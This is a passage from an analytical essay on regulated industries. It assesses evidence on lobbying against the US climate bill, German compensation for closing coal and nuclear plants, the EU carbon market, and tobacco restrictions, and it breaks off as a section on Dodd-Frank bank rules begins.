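A researcher who knows *V* from share prices and *x* from lobbying reports can therefore estimate *a* and *b* by comparing firms. Suppose *b* is 0.5. If a firm would lose $1 billion if the bill passed and spends $4 million on lobbying, the equation implies that it cut the bill's chance of passing by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth $8 million to the firm. If another firm would gain $1 billion but spends only $1 million, the equation implies that its lobbying was less productive and raised the bill's chance by 0.2 points. Had both firms spent the same amount, the loser would have moved the odds twice as far. If the winners have more at stake, they can therefore spend more in total than the losers and still move the odds less.

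Meng and Rode added up such effects across the listed firms that lobbied. They estimate that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent. Previous research had estimated that the bill would have prevented $467 billion in worldwide climate damage, in 2018 dollars. Multiplying that by the 13-point drop gives the $60 billion in the title of McMahon's article. That figure does not subtract what the bill would have cost companies and consumers.

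Lobbying appears to have been a good investment for the firms. Lowering the chance of a $150 billion loss by 13 percentage points is worth almost $20 billion to shareholders, while both sides together spent $700 million. An earlier version of the study, which Rode summarizes on his institute's website, estimated that firms that lobbied earned an average return of over 400 percent. It also estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chances by up to 12 points, at a social cost of $45 billion.

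Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that the losers might have done better because they were better at organizing, at finding out what the policy would do or at lobbying on related issues, but that their data couldn't separate these explanations. The Senate's rules may also explain it, since opponents needed only 41 votes and supporters needed 60.

### How much weight the 13 points can bear

The estimates rely on a tiny betting market, in which 143 people traded $190,000 worth of the contract over its whole life. One trader bought 38 percent of the contracts and another sold 22 percent. Meng's estimate of the bill's cost stayed broadly similar when he dropped the days on which either of them was active, and when he separately allowed for trading volume and for how concentrated the buying was. The contract's price also moved sensibly on days of big political news, and European carbon permits reacted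 roughly as the bill's trading provisions implied they should. Meng couldn't rule out some bias, but the market seems to have been good enough to estimate the total loss.

It is much less clear that Meng's method was good enough to sort individual companies into winners and losers. Suppose the noise in a share's two-day return is 2.8 percent, as in the earlier example. Meng had 111 two-day periods. If the bill's odds typically moved by 4 percentage points in each, the standard error of a single firm's γ would be nearly 7 percent, while the average γ was around −2 percent. Many firms would therefore be misclassified, which might explain why Chevron appears as a winner and Marathon Oil as a loser, and why an insurer is among the biggest losers. But random misclassification should shrink a difference between the groups, so it probably didn't create the one that Meng and Rode found.

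The argument depends on that difference, because without it the winners' larger budgets would have helped the bill. In Meng's 2014 draft, the difference was not statistically significant. Winners that spent 1 percent more on lobbying had gains 0.36 percent larger, and the corresponding figure for losers was 0.45 percent. The difference was significant in the 2019 version, after changes to the data and methods. Such changes are normal in research, but a conclusion that appears only in the later version deserves less confidence than one that appears in both.

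The 2014 regression also measures both value and lobbying in dollars, and adjusts for a firm's industry but not its size. Larger companies lose more dollars from the same percentage loss, and they have bigger lobbying budgets whatever the bill. Size alone could therefore explain some of the relation between stakes and spending.

The spending figures may include lobbying on unrelated issues, because lobbying reports give a single total for all the issues on the form. Meng's draft counted the full amount on every form that mentioned the bill, and got $1.5 billion. He thought the other issues were mostly closely related, but that is doubtful for some firms. FedEx and UPS, both on the list of big-spending losers, were fighting each other in 2009 and 2010 over a provision in an aviation bill that would have made it easier for FedEx workers to unionize.

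The effect of lobbying was also never observed, because there was only one bill, which failed, and no similar bills with more or less lobbying to compare it with. The 13 points come from assuming that firms knew how much their money would achieve and spent accordingly. If losers spent more for some other reason, such as shareholders who expected a fight, the model would wrongly attribute the extra spending to more effective lobbying. Firms may also have been trying to improve the bill rather than to kill it. In his 2014 draft, Meng himself interpreted the link between spending and value as reflecting better terms that firms had obtained from legislators.

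The calculation covers only listed firms, which McMahon says accounted for about 86 percent of the spending. It omits private companies, advocacy groups, and any lobbying before mid-2009, the period when the House committee was allocating permits.

Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other reasons the Senate failed to act: the loss of the Democrats' sixtieth vote after Kennedy's death, Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party. The BP oil spill came in April 2010, while the country was still recovering from a deep recession. Meng and Rode concede that they can't isolate the influence of such events.

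Even if their model is exactly right, lobbying probably didn't cause the bill's defeat. They estimate that the bill had a 45 percent chance of failing without lobbying and a 58 percent chance with it. If lobbying never rescued a bill that would otherwise have failed, the chance that it caused this defeat is 13 out of 58, or about 22 percent. In the accompanying commentary, *Costs of climate politics*, Prieur (2019) went further, writing that the research showed how "direct lobbying has blocked climate legislation". The estimate supports only the weaker claim that lobbying made an uncertain bill noticeably less likely to pass.

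Later researchers have mostly built on the result instead of testing it. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (Jacoby, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) models the House vote with equations of the kind used for epidemics. In the model, undecided members move toward yes or no at rates that depend on their colleagues, donations and the number of lobbyists, which peaked at about 581. Firms spend a fixed share of what they would gain or lose, an idea from Meng and Rode. The model came within 5 percent of the actual vote. But it has many adjustable rates and only one vote to match, and the bill passed in that vote, so the model offers little evidence about the Senate. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) covers more than this one bill.

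### Paying the losers with free permits

Meng and Rode also asked whether a different bill would have done better. A free permit is worth its market price to the company that receives it, because the company can use it or sell it. Giving permits away can therefore reduce a firm's loss without raising total emissions, since the cap stays the same. The government gives up the money it would have made from selling the permits.

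Giving fuel producers a modest share of the permits for free may be enough to protect their profits. When a cap raises the price of fuel, producers collect the higher price whether or not they paid for their permits. A 2007 Congressional Budget Office report, quoted in Reason's *Green Money* (2009), estimated that giving every permit to fossil fuel producers would double the share values of oil and gas companies and raise those of coal companies more than sevenfold. Meng cites a study by Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder which found that free permits for 15 percent of emissions would preserve the oil and gas industry's profits, and that 4.3 percent would be enough for coal. Waxman-Markey gave away far more than this, but it didn't target the firms that would lose the most. Some permits went to local electricity distributors, and manufacturers qualified based on their industry.

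In their simulations, Meng and Rode added free permits to those already in the bill and compared three ways of sharing them out. Giving firms permits in proportion to their losses improved the bill's chances more than giving equal shares to all firms or to all losing firms. This is because, in their model, firms with smaller losses spend less on lobbying, and lobbying by the biggest losers does the most damage to the bill. Meng told Gabbatiss that if lobbying threatens the whole policy, the government might as well use some of the permit revenue "to neutralise some of the political opposition in a targeted way".

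The simulation assumes that the government knows each firm's loss and that nobody changes their behavior to get more permits. Neither assumption is safe. Share prices are harder to fake than a company's own account of its costs, but judging by the figures above, they are very noisy for a single firm. An offer of valuable permits also gives firms a new reason to lobby. *Lobbying for Emissions Allowances*, a study of the US acid rain program, found that the interests of power companies' shareholders influenced who got free permits. Meng and Rode warn that openly choosing which companies to compensate could be unpopular. In the House, the permits helped to assemble a majority, but they also let opponents argue that the bill was a giveaway to big business.

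## Power plant closures and carbon permits in Europe

Meng and Rode simulated what happens when a government pays the firms that stand to lose most. Germany has made such payments, first for coal plants and later for nuclear reactors. The European Union did something similar in 2005, when it capped carbon emissions and gave companies most of the permits they needed for free. These cases show what the payments achieved and how much they cost.

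### The levy on old coal plants

In March 2015 Germany's economy ministry proposed an extra charge on carbon dioxide from power plants more than 20 years old. A plant just over that age could emit 7 million tonnes a year per gigawatt of capacity without paying the charge, and a plant over 40 years old could emit 3 million. Above those limits, the owner would pay up to €20 a tonne. Few hard-coal plants would exceed the limits, so nearly all of the cost fell on lignite, a soft brown coal that power companies burn next to the mine. RWE had the most at stake. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2019) calculated that old lignite plants made up 31 percent of RWE's generating capacity, against 8 percent at its rival E.ON, and that the charge would cut RWE's profits by 18 percent.

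Industry, trade unions and politicians protested against the levy. In May the miners' union proposed that the government instead pay companies to take lignite plants off the market and keep them ready for emergencies. On July 2 the governing coalition dropped the levy and adopted a smaller version of the union's plan. The owners of 2.7 gigawatts, 13 percent of Germany's lignite capacity, would receive €1.61 billion before closing the plants for good, and electricity customers would pay through network fees. But parliament's research service warned that the payments might break EU rules on state aid, which limit subsidies that distort competition. On September 14 the European Commission announced that it was considering a formal procedure.

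Sen and von Schickfus measured cumulative abnormal returns over the five days around each piece of news, then averaged them for each stage:

| Stage (2015) | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|
| Levy proposed and softened | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Paid reserve proposed and adopted | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Payments challenged | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the returns in the last row are statistically significant. Sen and von Schickfus conclude that investors expected the government to compensate the companies from the beginning, so neither the levy nor the paid reserve moved share prices much. Trading in German electricity futures jumped on the day of the first reports about the levy, so investors hadn't missed the news.

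However, the challenge probably did not cause all of the September fall. On September 10, inside the same five-day window, the media reported a study which concluded that the utilities had set aside too little money for dismantling reactors and storing nuclear waste. E.ON, which had more nuclear capacity than RWE but much less lignite and no plants in the reserve, fell 22 percent in that window, while RWE fell 15 percent. Sen and von Schickfus tried to remove the effect of the nuclear news by comparing both companies with EnBW, a utility with reactors but no lignite plants old enough for the levy, and their results barely changed. But *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) reports that only about 1 percent of EnBW's shares traded freely in 2011. If that was still true in 2015, EnBW's share price was a poor measure of news about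 the industry.

RWE's 15 percent fall was also too large for the levy alone to explain. If the Commission's announcement raised the chance of an uncompensated levy by 30 percentage points, the fall would imply a 50 percent loss from a levy that was certain to happen. Sen and von Schickfus calculated a loss of 18 percent, which they regard as an upper bound.

The flat prices in March are also ambiguous. If the first reports had raised the levy's chance from zero to 30 percent, RWE's shares should have fallen by about 5.4 percent. The standard error for a single announcement was about 3 percent, so the test could easily have missed a fall of that size. Investors may also have thought that the levy would never pass, with or without compensation, and the coalition did abandon it after little more than three months. The small market reaction therefore did not imply that resistance would be weak.

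The Commission approved the payments in 2016. When Germany later set a 2038 deadline for ending all coal power, it agreed to pay the lignite companies another €4.35 billion.

### The nuclear exit

Germany's nuclear companies received less money relative to their losses, and much later, yet the restriction on them stayed in place. A 2002 law had scheduled the country's reactors to close by about 2022 to 2025. In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. Three months later an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster in Japan. On March 14, 2011, the next trading day, the German government suspended the extension for three months and announced the immediate shutdown of almost half the reactors. On June 30 parliament voted to close all of them by 2022.

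Four companies operated all 17 reactors, so the losses were highly concentrated. *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011) covers the three listed ones: E.ON, RWE and EnBW. On March 14 their shares returned on average 3.3 percentage points less than the market model predicted. Together the companies lost €4.4 billion in market value that day and €7.4 billion over two days, though part of this came from a general fall in share prices. Ferstl and colleagues left out EnBW because so few of its shares traded. On the first day they found abnormal returns of −5.0 percent for E.ON and −4.5 percent for RWE. After a week the average loss was 6.4 percent, and the shares recovered only slightly over the next four weeks.

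In the published version of their study, Betzer and colleagues (2013) attribute the losses to Germany's policy rather than to the accident. The three companies' shares hadn't fallen on the day of the earthquake, and US utilities barely reacted to the German announcement. But the scale of the accident became clear only over the weekend, and the government didn't announce its policy until 4:05 on Monday afternoon, late in the trading day. The French utility EDF also fell by 3.1 percent more than expected that day, although France kept its nuclear policy. Some of the German loss may therefore reflect the accident. On the other hand, the suspension was only temporary at that point. If it raised the chance of a permanent exit by 50 percentage points, the implied loss from a permanent exit would be twice the part of the fall due to policy.

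E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, challenged the withdrawal of the extension in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Wilhelm and Grittmann 2016), and Vattenfall also began international arbitration. In December 2016 the court, in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), upheld most of the exit law but ruled that parts of it violated the right to property. The legislature had to compensate the companies for some of the electricity they could no longer generate and for investments they had made because of the extension. The legislature's first attempt to do so never took effect, and in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) the court held that the legislature still hadn't met its obligation.

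The German government and the four nuclear companies settled in March 2021 for €2.43 billion. World Nuclear News, in *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, gives the amounts: €1,425 million for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. Most of the money was for electricity the companies could no longer generate, priced at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, which works out to about 69 million megawatt-hours. Only €142.5 million was for wasted investments, according to the German Environment Ministry. In return, the companies ended all their lawsuits and the arbitration. The last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

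The three listed companies received about €1 billion between them, less than a quarter of the market value they had lost in a single day ten years earlier. They recovered more through a separate lawsuit over a tax on nuclear fuel, which the court struck down in 2017. The government had to refund more than €6 billion.

Several things may explain why such concentrated losses didn't defeat the exit:

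- The companies had lived with a phase-out law since 2002, and the 2011 law mostly took back a concession that was little more than six months old.
- After Fukushima, nuclear power was a national question of the kind on which Olson thought industries were weak. On March 27 the Greens won the state election in Baden-Württemberg, which the Christian Democrats had governed for almost 60 years.
- Parliament voted 108 days after the first announcement. Opponents of the US climate bill had more than a year to work against it, and needed only 41 senators to stop it.
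- Other companies gained. Over the 20 trading days after the earthquake, German renewable energy companies gained €1.9 billion in market value, while the nuclear companies lost €2.1 billion. Betzer and colleagues note that Germany had subsidized renewable energy for years and already had established companies in the sector.

Public opinion and speed seem the most convincing explanations for the vote. The companies that gained were small before Fukushima, and their gains came after the government had changed course, so these companies are more likely to have helped preserve the exit than to have caused it. Compensation can't explain the vote, because the nuclear plant owners didn't reach a settlement for another ten years. A test like Meng and Rode's isn't possible here, since Germany had no public register of lobbying until 2022.

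### Why cheaper permits hurt polluters

The EU's carbon market gave companies an even better deal than the coal reserve did. The market opened in 2005 and covered power plants and large factories. Governments gave most companies permits for nearly all of their emissions, and often for more. Nobody had reliable figures for total emissions until late April 2006, when the first national reports leaked and showed that permits were less scarce than traders had thought. The permit price fell from €28 a tonne to €14 in three days.

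*Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chong and Mansur, 2013) examined 552 European stocks when the price of EU carbon permits fell by about half in late April 2006. Shares of polluting companies fell, although they should have risen if a carbon price were simply a cost. Over three days, the abnormal return was −3.1 percent for makers of basic metals, −1.7 percent for electricity and gas companies, and −0.5 percent for all the stocks together.

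The explanation is that free permits, like those in the Waxman-Markey bill, still have a market value. A power company that uses a permit can't sell it, so it produces electricity only if the price covers the value of the permit as well as the fuel. The price of electricity therefore rises with the price of permits. Leaving out changes in output and in the cost of other inputs, each €1 rise in the permit price changes a company's profit by

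*k* × *q* + (*A* − *r* × *q*)

where *q* is the company's output, *k* is the resulting rise in the price of its product, *A* is the number of permits it received for free, and *r* is its emissions per unit of output.

Suppose coal plants set the price of electricity, emit one tonne per megawatt-hour and pass on the full price of a permit. If the permit price rises by €1, a coal company with free permits for 80 percent of its emissions earns €1 more per megawatt-hour and pays €0.20 more for the permits it must buy, a gain of €0.80. A nuclear company with no permits and no emissions gains the full €1. If the permit price falls by €14, the coal company loses €11.20 per megawatt-hour and the nuclear company loses €14. A coal company that had to buy all its permits would lose nothing.

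The reactions of individual power companies roughly fit this pattern. Fortum, which produced much of its electricity without fossil fuels, lost 8.8 percent, and the nuclear company British Energy lost 7.1 percent. The coal-fired generator Drax lost only 1.9 percent. Bushnell and colleagues also report that the price of contracts for future electricity in Germany and France fell about 10 percent. In the other regulated industries, where companies on the whole had more permits than they needed, each extra tonne of free permits was associated with a loss of about €27 in market value.

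The results come from only three days of trading, and estimates over a 30-day window were much less precise. The leak may also have made investors expect fewer free permits in later years, which would have lowered share prices for a different reason. Still, the pattern across companies is hard to explain if investors saw the carbon market only as a cost. The restriction benefited many of these established companies, though not by keeping out competitors, as some tobacco rules have done. From 2013 the EU made most power companies buy their permits at auction.

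### From opposition to bargaining

Compensation can give a company more reason to lobby for a larger payment than to lobby against the closure itself. Suppose a closure would cost a company €2 billion. A campaign that cut the chance of the closure by five percentage points would be worth €100 million. If the government offers €1.6 billion in compensation, the company's net loss falls to €400 million, and the same campaign is worth only €20 million. A campaign that raised the payment by a tenth would be worth €160 million.

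This is roughly what happened with Germany's reactors. After the 2016 judgment, RWE acknowledged in *German Federal Constitutional Court rules parts of 13th amendment to Nuclear Energy* (2016) that the exit would go ahead. The later disputes were about money. When the government settled, its ministries said the deal had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out", according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*.

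The timing of the government's offer also matters. With the reactors, it passed the restriction before negotiating the payment, and it got the full restriction. With coal, it offered the money while the levy was still a proposal, and settled for a much weaker restriction in exchange for the companies' consent. The levy would have applied to 29 percent of Germany's lignite capacity, more than twice the share that went into the reserve.

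One objection to such payments is that governments tend to overpay. In Sen and von Schickfus's model, the reserve would have left RWE's profits slightly higher than with no policy, because the company would have received the payment and also benefited from higher electricity prices. Simulations that Bushnell and colleagues cite extend Bovenberg and Goulder's result for oil and coal to many other industries, where giving companies free permits for less than 20 percent of their emissions would have protected profits. The prospect of compensation gives companies another reason to exaggerate their losses.

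Another objection is that investors who expect compensation have little reason to demand that companies stop building plants that will have to close, so money keeps going into them. Sen and von Schickfus call compensation "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy", because once investors expect it, a government that refuses to pay risks a sudden fall in share prices. They recommend that governments announce early whether they will pay. Compensation also raises a question of fairness, because customers and taxpayers pay companies to stop doing harm.

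Apart from politics, the best argument for compensating companies is that they sometimes invest because a government has encouraged them to. The nuclear settlement included €142.5 million for such investments, which companies had made during the few months when official policy was to let their reactors run longer.

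## Tobacco restrictions that stalled and restrictions that helped incumbents

Germany paid utilities to close power plants. American cigarette makers received no compensation when they lost television advertising in 1971, or when they agreed in 1998 to pay the states billions of dollars a year, but their profits mostly held up. Government attempts to change what goes into a cigarette were a much greater threat to them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in 2017 that it would seek to cut the nicotine in cigarettes, and in 2018 that it would seek to ban menthol. Neither rule is in force.

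Much of the difference comes from incumbent gain, a rise in established firms' profits because a restriction limits competition or entry. A rule can reduce an industry's sales and still raise its profits if it also stops firms from undercutting or outspending one another.

### The advertising ban of 1971

In 1970 Congress banned cigarette commercials from television and radio, starting on January 2, 1971. According to Doron's 1979 article *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, six companies sold over 99 percent of American cigarettes at the time. They seldom competed on price and instead competed through advertising, which in Doron's view mainly moved smokers from one brand to another.

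Suppose two such companies each earn $100 million before advertising. A campaign costs $30 million and takes $50 million of profit from the rival if the rival doesn't advertise. A company that advertises alone earns $120 million and leaves the other with $50 million. If both advertise, the campaigns cancel out and each earns $70 million. Each company earns more by advertising, whatever the rival does, so both advertise and earn $30 million less than if neither had. Antitrust law forbids them from agreeing to stop, but an advertising ban would have the same effect.

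*How Smoking Increased* gives figures that fit this account. The industry's advertising spending rose by half between 1956–63 and 1964–71, but fell by $80 million from 1970 to 1971, even though companies bought more space in newspapers and magazines. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) reports that advertising did not significantly affect total demand before or after the ban, but that it stimulated competition among the companies before the ban. The ban also made entry harder, since a new company could no longer introduce its brand nationwide on television.

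The companies also got rid of the anti-smoking commercials. Under the Fairness Doctrine, broadcasters that aired one side of a controversial issue had to air the other. The Federal Communications Commission applied this rule to cigarettes in 1967, which gave anti-smoking groups free airtime worth about $50 million a year. Smoking per person fell by an average of 2.6 percent a year while the anti-smoking commercials ran. Once cigarette commercials disappeared, stations no longer had to give the other side free time.

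Doron points out that cigarette sales then grew by 2.5 percent a year for five years. Population growth explains most of this. In figures compiled in *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer 1998), total consumption rose 13 percent between 1970 and 1975, but consumption per adult rose only 3 percent. The ban probably helped sales a little, or at least interrupted their decline.

The share-price evidence is mixed. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin concluded in 1988 that the advertising ban had benefited cigarette companies' shareholders. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, retested the ban's effect and got results that conflicted with an earlier study, presumably Mitchell and Mulherin's. Wooster and Gallet (2005), in *Settling the Smoke*, studied five listed cigarette makers on 23 dates between 1964 and 1971 and estimated that antismoking policies had cost the industry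 about $1.5 billion. That total covers seven years of policies, so the advertising ban could have helped the companies even though the policies as a whole hurt them. Investors had plenty of time to anticipate the ban. In 1968 the brokerage Smith, Barney estimated that ending the commercials would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25 percent at R. J. Reynolds and by over 60 percent at Liggett and Myers and at Lorillard.

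The companies' actions are more informative. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the industry, told the Senate that the companies would stop broadcast advertising by September 1970 if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. The industry turned down the broadcasters' plan to phase out the commercials over four years. A company that expects to lose money from a restriction doesn't usually ask for it to start earlier. But regulators had already threatened a ban, so the offer may partly have been an attempt to get good terms for something the companies couldn't prevent. The main losers were the broadcasters, and six radio companies sued to overturn the law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. Their suit failed, and the ban remains in force.

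### The 1998 settlement

In the 1990s the states sued the cigarette companies to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people, had spent treating smokers' illnesses. In June 1997 the largest companies and most state attorneys general agreed on a national deal. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that it would have cut the companies' annual profits of roughly $8 billion by about $1 billion, while raising about $13 billion a year for the government. Smokers would have paid most of the difference through higher prices.

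The deal needed an act of Congress, partly because the price rises and the provisions against new competitors might have broken antitrust law. Anti-smoking groups that had refused to join the negotiations got the Senate to rewrite the bill into one the industry opposed. The companies ran television commercials calling it a huge tax increase, and they reported spending about $70 million on federal lobbying in 1998, more than in any year since. The Senate killed the bill on June 17.

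Five months later, four companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states had already settled. *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004) gives the agreement's headline cost as $206 billion. The companies accepted limits on marketing, including bans on billboards and cartoon characters, and the states dropped their claims.

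The payments depend on how many cigarettes a company sells from then on, so they work like a tax on each pack. Shareholders would have borne a fixed fine, because a company already charging its most profitable price can't recover the fine by charging more. A cost per pack imposed on all the main companies at once lets them raise prices together. In 1999 the payments came to 40 cents a pack. Sloan and colleagues found that the retail price rose 73 cents, or 64 cents after allowing for extra coupons and promotions. The economist Jeremy Bulow later estimated that the companies had raised prices by about $2 a carton, or 20 cents a pack, beyond all their added costs. Snyder (2007) reports that this extra increase was about equal to the cost of making the cigarettes.

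Higher prices were so profitable because smokers don't cut back much. Bulow and Klemperer put the price elasticity of demand at about −0.4, so a 10 percent price rise reduces sales by about 4 percent. In 1997 the average pack sold for $1.90 and earned the manufacturer 33 cents. If every company had added 10 cents, the price would have risen 5.3 percent and sales would have fallen 2.1 percent. Profit would have risen from 33 cents to about 42 cents for each pack previously sold, a gain of 28 percent. A company that raised its price alone would have lost customers to the others. As with free carbon permits in Europe, the restriction let established companies charge more for their product.

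A new company that hadn't signed the tobacco settlement could have undercut those that had by selling its cigarettes 40 cents cheaper. *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (Cutler, Gruber and colleagues, 2000) describes how the settlement dealt with this. If the companies that signed lost market share to those that didn't, their payments to the states could fall. A state could protect its payments by passing a model law that made the other companies deposit a similar amount per pack in escrow to cover future lawsuits. Every state therefore had a financial reason to make entry more expensive. By April 2000, more than half had passed the law.

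The protection was incomplete, and the original signers still lost market share after 1998. Snyder reports that in 2007 they were trying to recover $1.3 billion from the states for failing to enforce the rules against their competitors. But Viscusi and Hersch found no evident change in the industry's concentration.

Tobacco shares surged on the day of the settlement, then fell the next day to below their pre-settlement level. Investors had known about the talks, so this small net change is a poor measure of the agreement's full effect. Still, Cutler and colleagues estimate that the payments through 2025 had a present value of about $105 billion, and a two-day reaction near zero would be unlikely if shareholders had unexpectedly had to pay much of that.

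Sloan and colleagues also calculated that $100 invested in tobacco companies at the start of 1999 had become $162 by the end of 2002, while the same investment in similar industries had become $112, and in the S&P 500 $73. The settlement can't be credited with the whole difference over four years. The technology crash made steady businesses like cigarettes more attractive, and tobacco shares had trailed similar industries before 1999, while investors feared the lawsuits. Sloan and colleagues acknowledge that the companies might have been worth even more if the states had never sued. But the returns do show that shareholders did not lose as much as one might expect from a $206 billion settlement.

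US cigarette sales fell from 452 billion in 1998 to 408 billion in 1999, and Cutler and colleagues expected the settlement to cut smoking by 11 to 13 percent in the long run. So the settlement worked as a public health measure even though it did little harm to the companies. It is still in force, and the companies have had good reason to keep it.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 law

The FDA first tried to regulate cigarettes in August 1996, when it declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes devices for delivering it. Its rule restricted sales and advertising to minors. The rule's effect on share prices is hard to isolate, because investors were also reacting that month to a Florida jury's award to a smoker. The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the FDA the power to regulate cigarettes this way, which ended the rule.

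Philip Morris then broke with the rest of the industry and backed a law that would give the FDA the power the Court said it lacked. Congress passed it in 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The companies probably split because the law favored the market leader. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and smokers tend to stay with their brand when nobody can advertise much. The law also required companies to get the FDA's permission before selling new tobacco products, while older products could stay on the market. These rules would make it harder for smaller companies to catch up with Marlboro through marketing or new products. Lorillard also earned most of its money from Newport, a menthol brand, and the law would let the FDA ban menthol later.

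Philip Morris said it wanted clear and predictable rules, and it may have meant it. A company can expect to gain from a rule and also think the rule is good, which makes it hard to judge the motives of AI developers that ask for limits. After the law passed, Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued to overturn its marketing restrictions, but Philip Morris did not join them.

The law also protects the whole industry by forbidding the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or reduce their nicotine to zero. After industry lobbying, it exempted menthol from its ban on cigarette flavors, as Romeo-Stuppy (2022) recounts in *The proposed rule of the FDA banning menthol as a characterizing flavor*.

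### Less nicotine and no menthol

The FDA could still lower nicotine to a nonaddictive level, and it could ban menthol by issuing its own rule. Both would reduce demand for the product, and neither would give companies a way to make up the loss by raising prices together.

| | Nicotine cap | Menthol ban |
|---|---|---|
| FDA announces its goal | July 2017 | November 2018 |
| One-day share reaction | Altria, −9.5% | British American Tobacco, about −10% |
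| FDA proposes a rule | January 2025 | April 2022 |
| Time from goal to proposal | 7½ years | 3½ years |
| Outcome by 2026 | Delayed, still not adopted | Blocked, withdrawn in January 2025 |

Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, lost about $13 billion of market value on July 28, 2017. The S&P 500 barely moved that day, so nearly all of the fall was abnormal. It was far larger than ordinary noise, at almost five standard deviations even assuming a daily standard deviation of 2 percent, which is high for a cigarette company.

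But 9.5 percent is a small fall for a rule that could have destroyed most of Altria's business. If an immediate cap would have cut the company's value by 80 percent, the fall implies that the announcement raised the chance of a cap by only 12 percentage points. Investors may instead have expected a long wait. At a discount rate of 8 percent, profits lost from the tenth year onward are worth less than half as much as profits lost from today, so a cap ten years away would imply a rise of about 26 points. The FDA also announced the same day that e-cigarette makers would get several more years to apply for approval, which was good news for companies that sold e-cigarettes and may have softened the fall.

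Investors seem to have taken the menthol ban more seriously. British American Tobacco had acquired the menthol brand Newport when it bought Reynolds in 2017, and analysts thought menthol brought in roughly a quarter of the company's profits. If a ban eliminated all of that profit, a 10 percent fall in the share price would imply that the ban had become 40 percentage points more likely. Many menthol smokers would have switched to other cigarettes, including some of the company's own, so the loss would have been smaller and the implied increase in probability larger. Altria depended less on menthol, and its shares fell only a few percent.

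The companies argued that the nicotine cap would amount to the cigarette ban that Congress had ruled out, and that smokers would turn to a black market. They also organized a public campaign against the menthol ban. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) describes a Rutgers University study of the 175,000 comments that the FDA received in 2022. It found that 97 percent were form letters opposing the ban, and nearly half of those letters used the same language as campaigns by Altria or Reynolds. The FDA said it needed ample time to review the comments, then missed deadlines in August 2023 and March 2024. In April 2024 the Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely, citing the immense amount of feedback. The Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

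### How much of the delay was lobbying

The letters probably mattered less than that sequence suggests. Steven Balla of George Washington University told The Examination that agencies usually respond to the substance of comments, not their number. The administration had a stronger reason to wait, because President Biden was running for re-election and needed Black voters, and about 80 percent of Black smokers use menthols. A conservative group was running TV ads against the ban, and some civil rights and police organizations warned that it would lead to illegal sales and biased policing.

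These worries are hard to separate from lobbying. Some organizations that raised them had received money from the tobacco industry, and cigarette companies had spent decades building ties with Black leaders. But other people were sincerely worried about policing, and the election would have made the ban risky even if the industry had stayed silent. Researchers have found no sign of such problems in Canada or the European Union, which have both banned menthol.

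Menthols made up only about 5 percent of Canadian cigarettes when Canada's ban took effect, against more than a third in the United States. Tobacco companies also opposed the Canadian and European Union bans but failed to stop them. This is what one would expect if larger losses produce stronger resistance, although the politics of race was also an obstacle to the American ban, and a much weaker one elsewhere.

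Lobbying explains even less of the delay to the nicotine cap, whose backers left office before it could take effect. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner who announced it, resigned in 2019, and the administration dropped the plan from its agenda later that year. The agency was by then dealing with a surge in teenage vaping, and soon with the pandemic. President Biden's officials revived the plan in 2022 but put menthol first, and proposed the cap only five days before they left office. It would cut the nicotine in a typical cigarette by more than 95 percent. New Zealand passed a similar cap in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect.

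The FDA also had ordinary reasons to be slow. Tobacco companies sue over almost every rule, and a court had already struck down the agency's first set of picture warnings in 2012, so officials needed a record that could survive in court. Companies can lose such cases and still benefit from the delay. If a company earns $10 billion a year and a rule would halve that, each year of delay is worth $5 billion, far more than any tobacco company spends on lobbying and lawyers in a year.

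The cap's prospects have not improved since, and Rutgers School of Public Health's *How a Nicotine Reduction Policy Could Reduce Smoking Disparities and Boost Productivity* (2026) still treated it as a future policy. Meanwhile, *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that the FDA has loosened its rules on new vapes and nicotine pouches, which could bring hundreds more products to market. The big cigarette companies also sell these products. The more of their profit comes from vapes and pouches, the less a cap on nicotine in cigarettes would cost them, so they might one day fight it less hard than they would have in 2017.

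## Bank rules weakened while they were being written

Regulators proposed the menthol ban but never adopted it. Bank regulators adopted most of the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, but weakened many of them first. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set broad goals and required the Federal Reserve and other agencies to write more than 300 detailed rules. Banks that had lost in Congress could therefore try again by lobbying the agencies.

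### How a law becomes a rule

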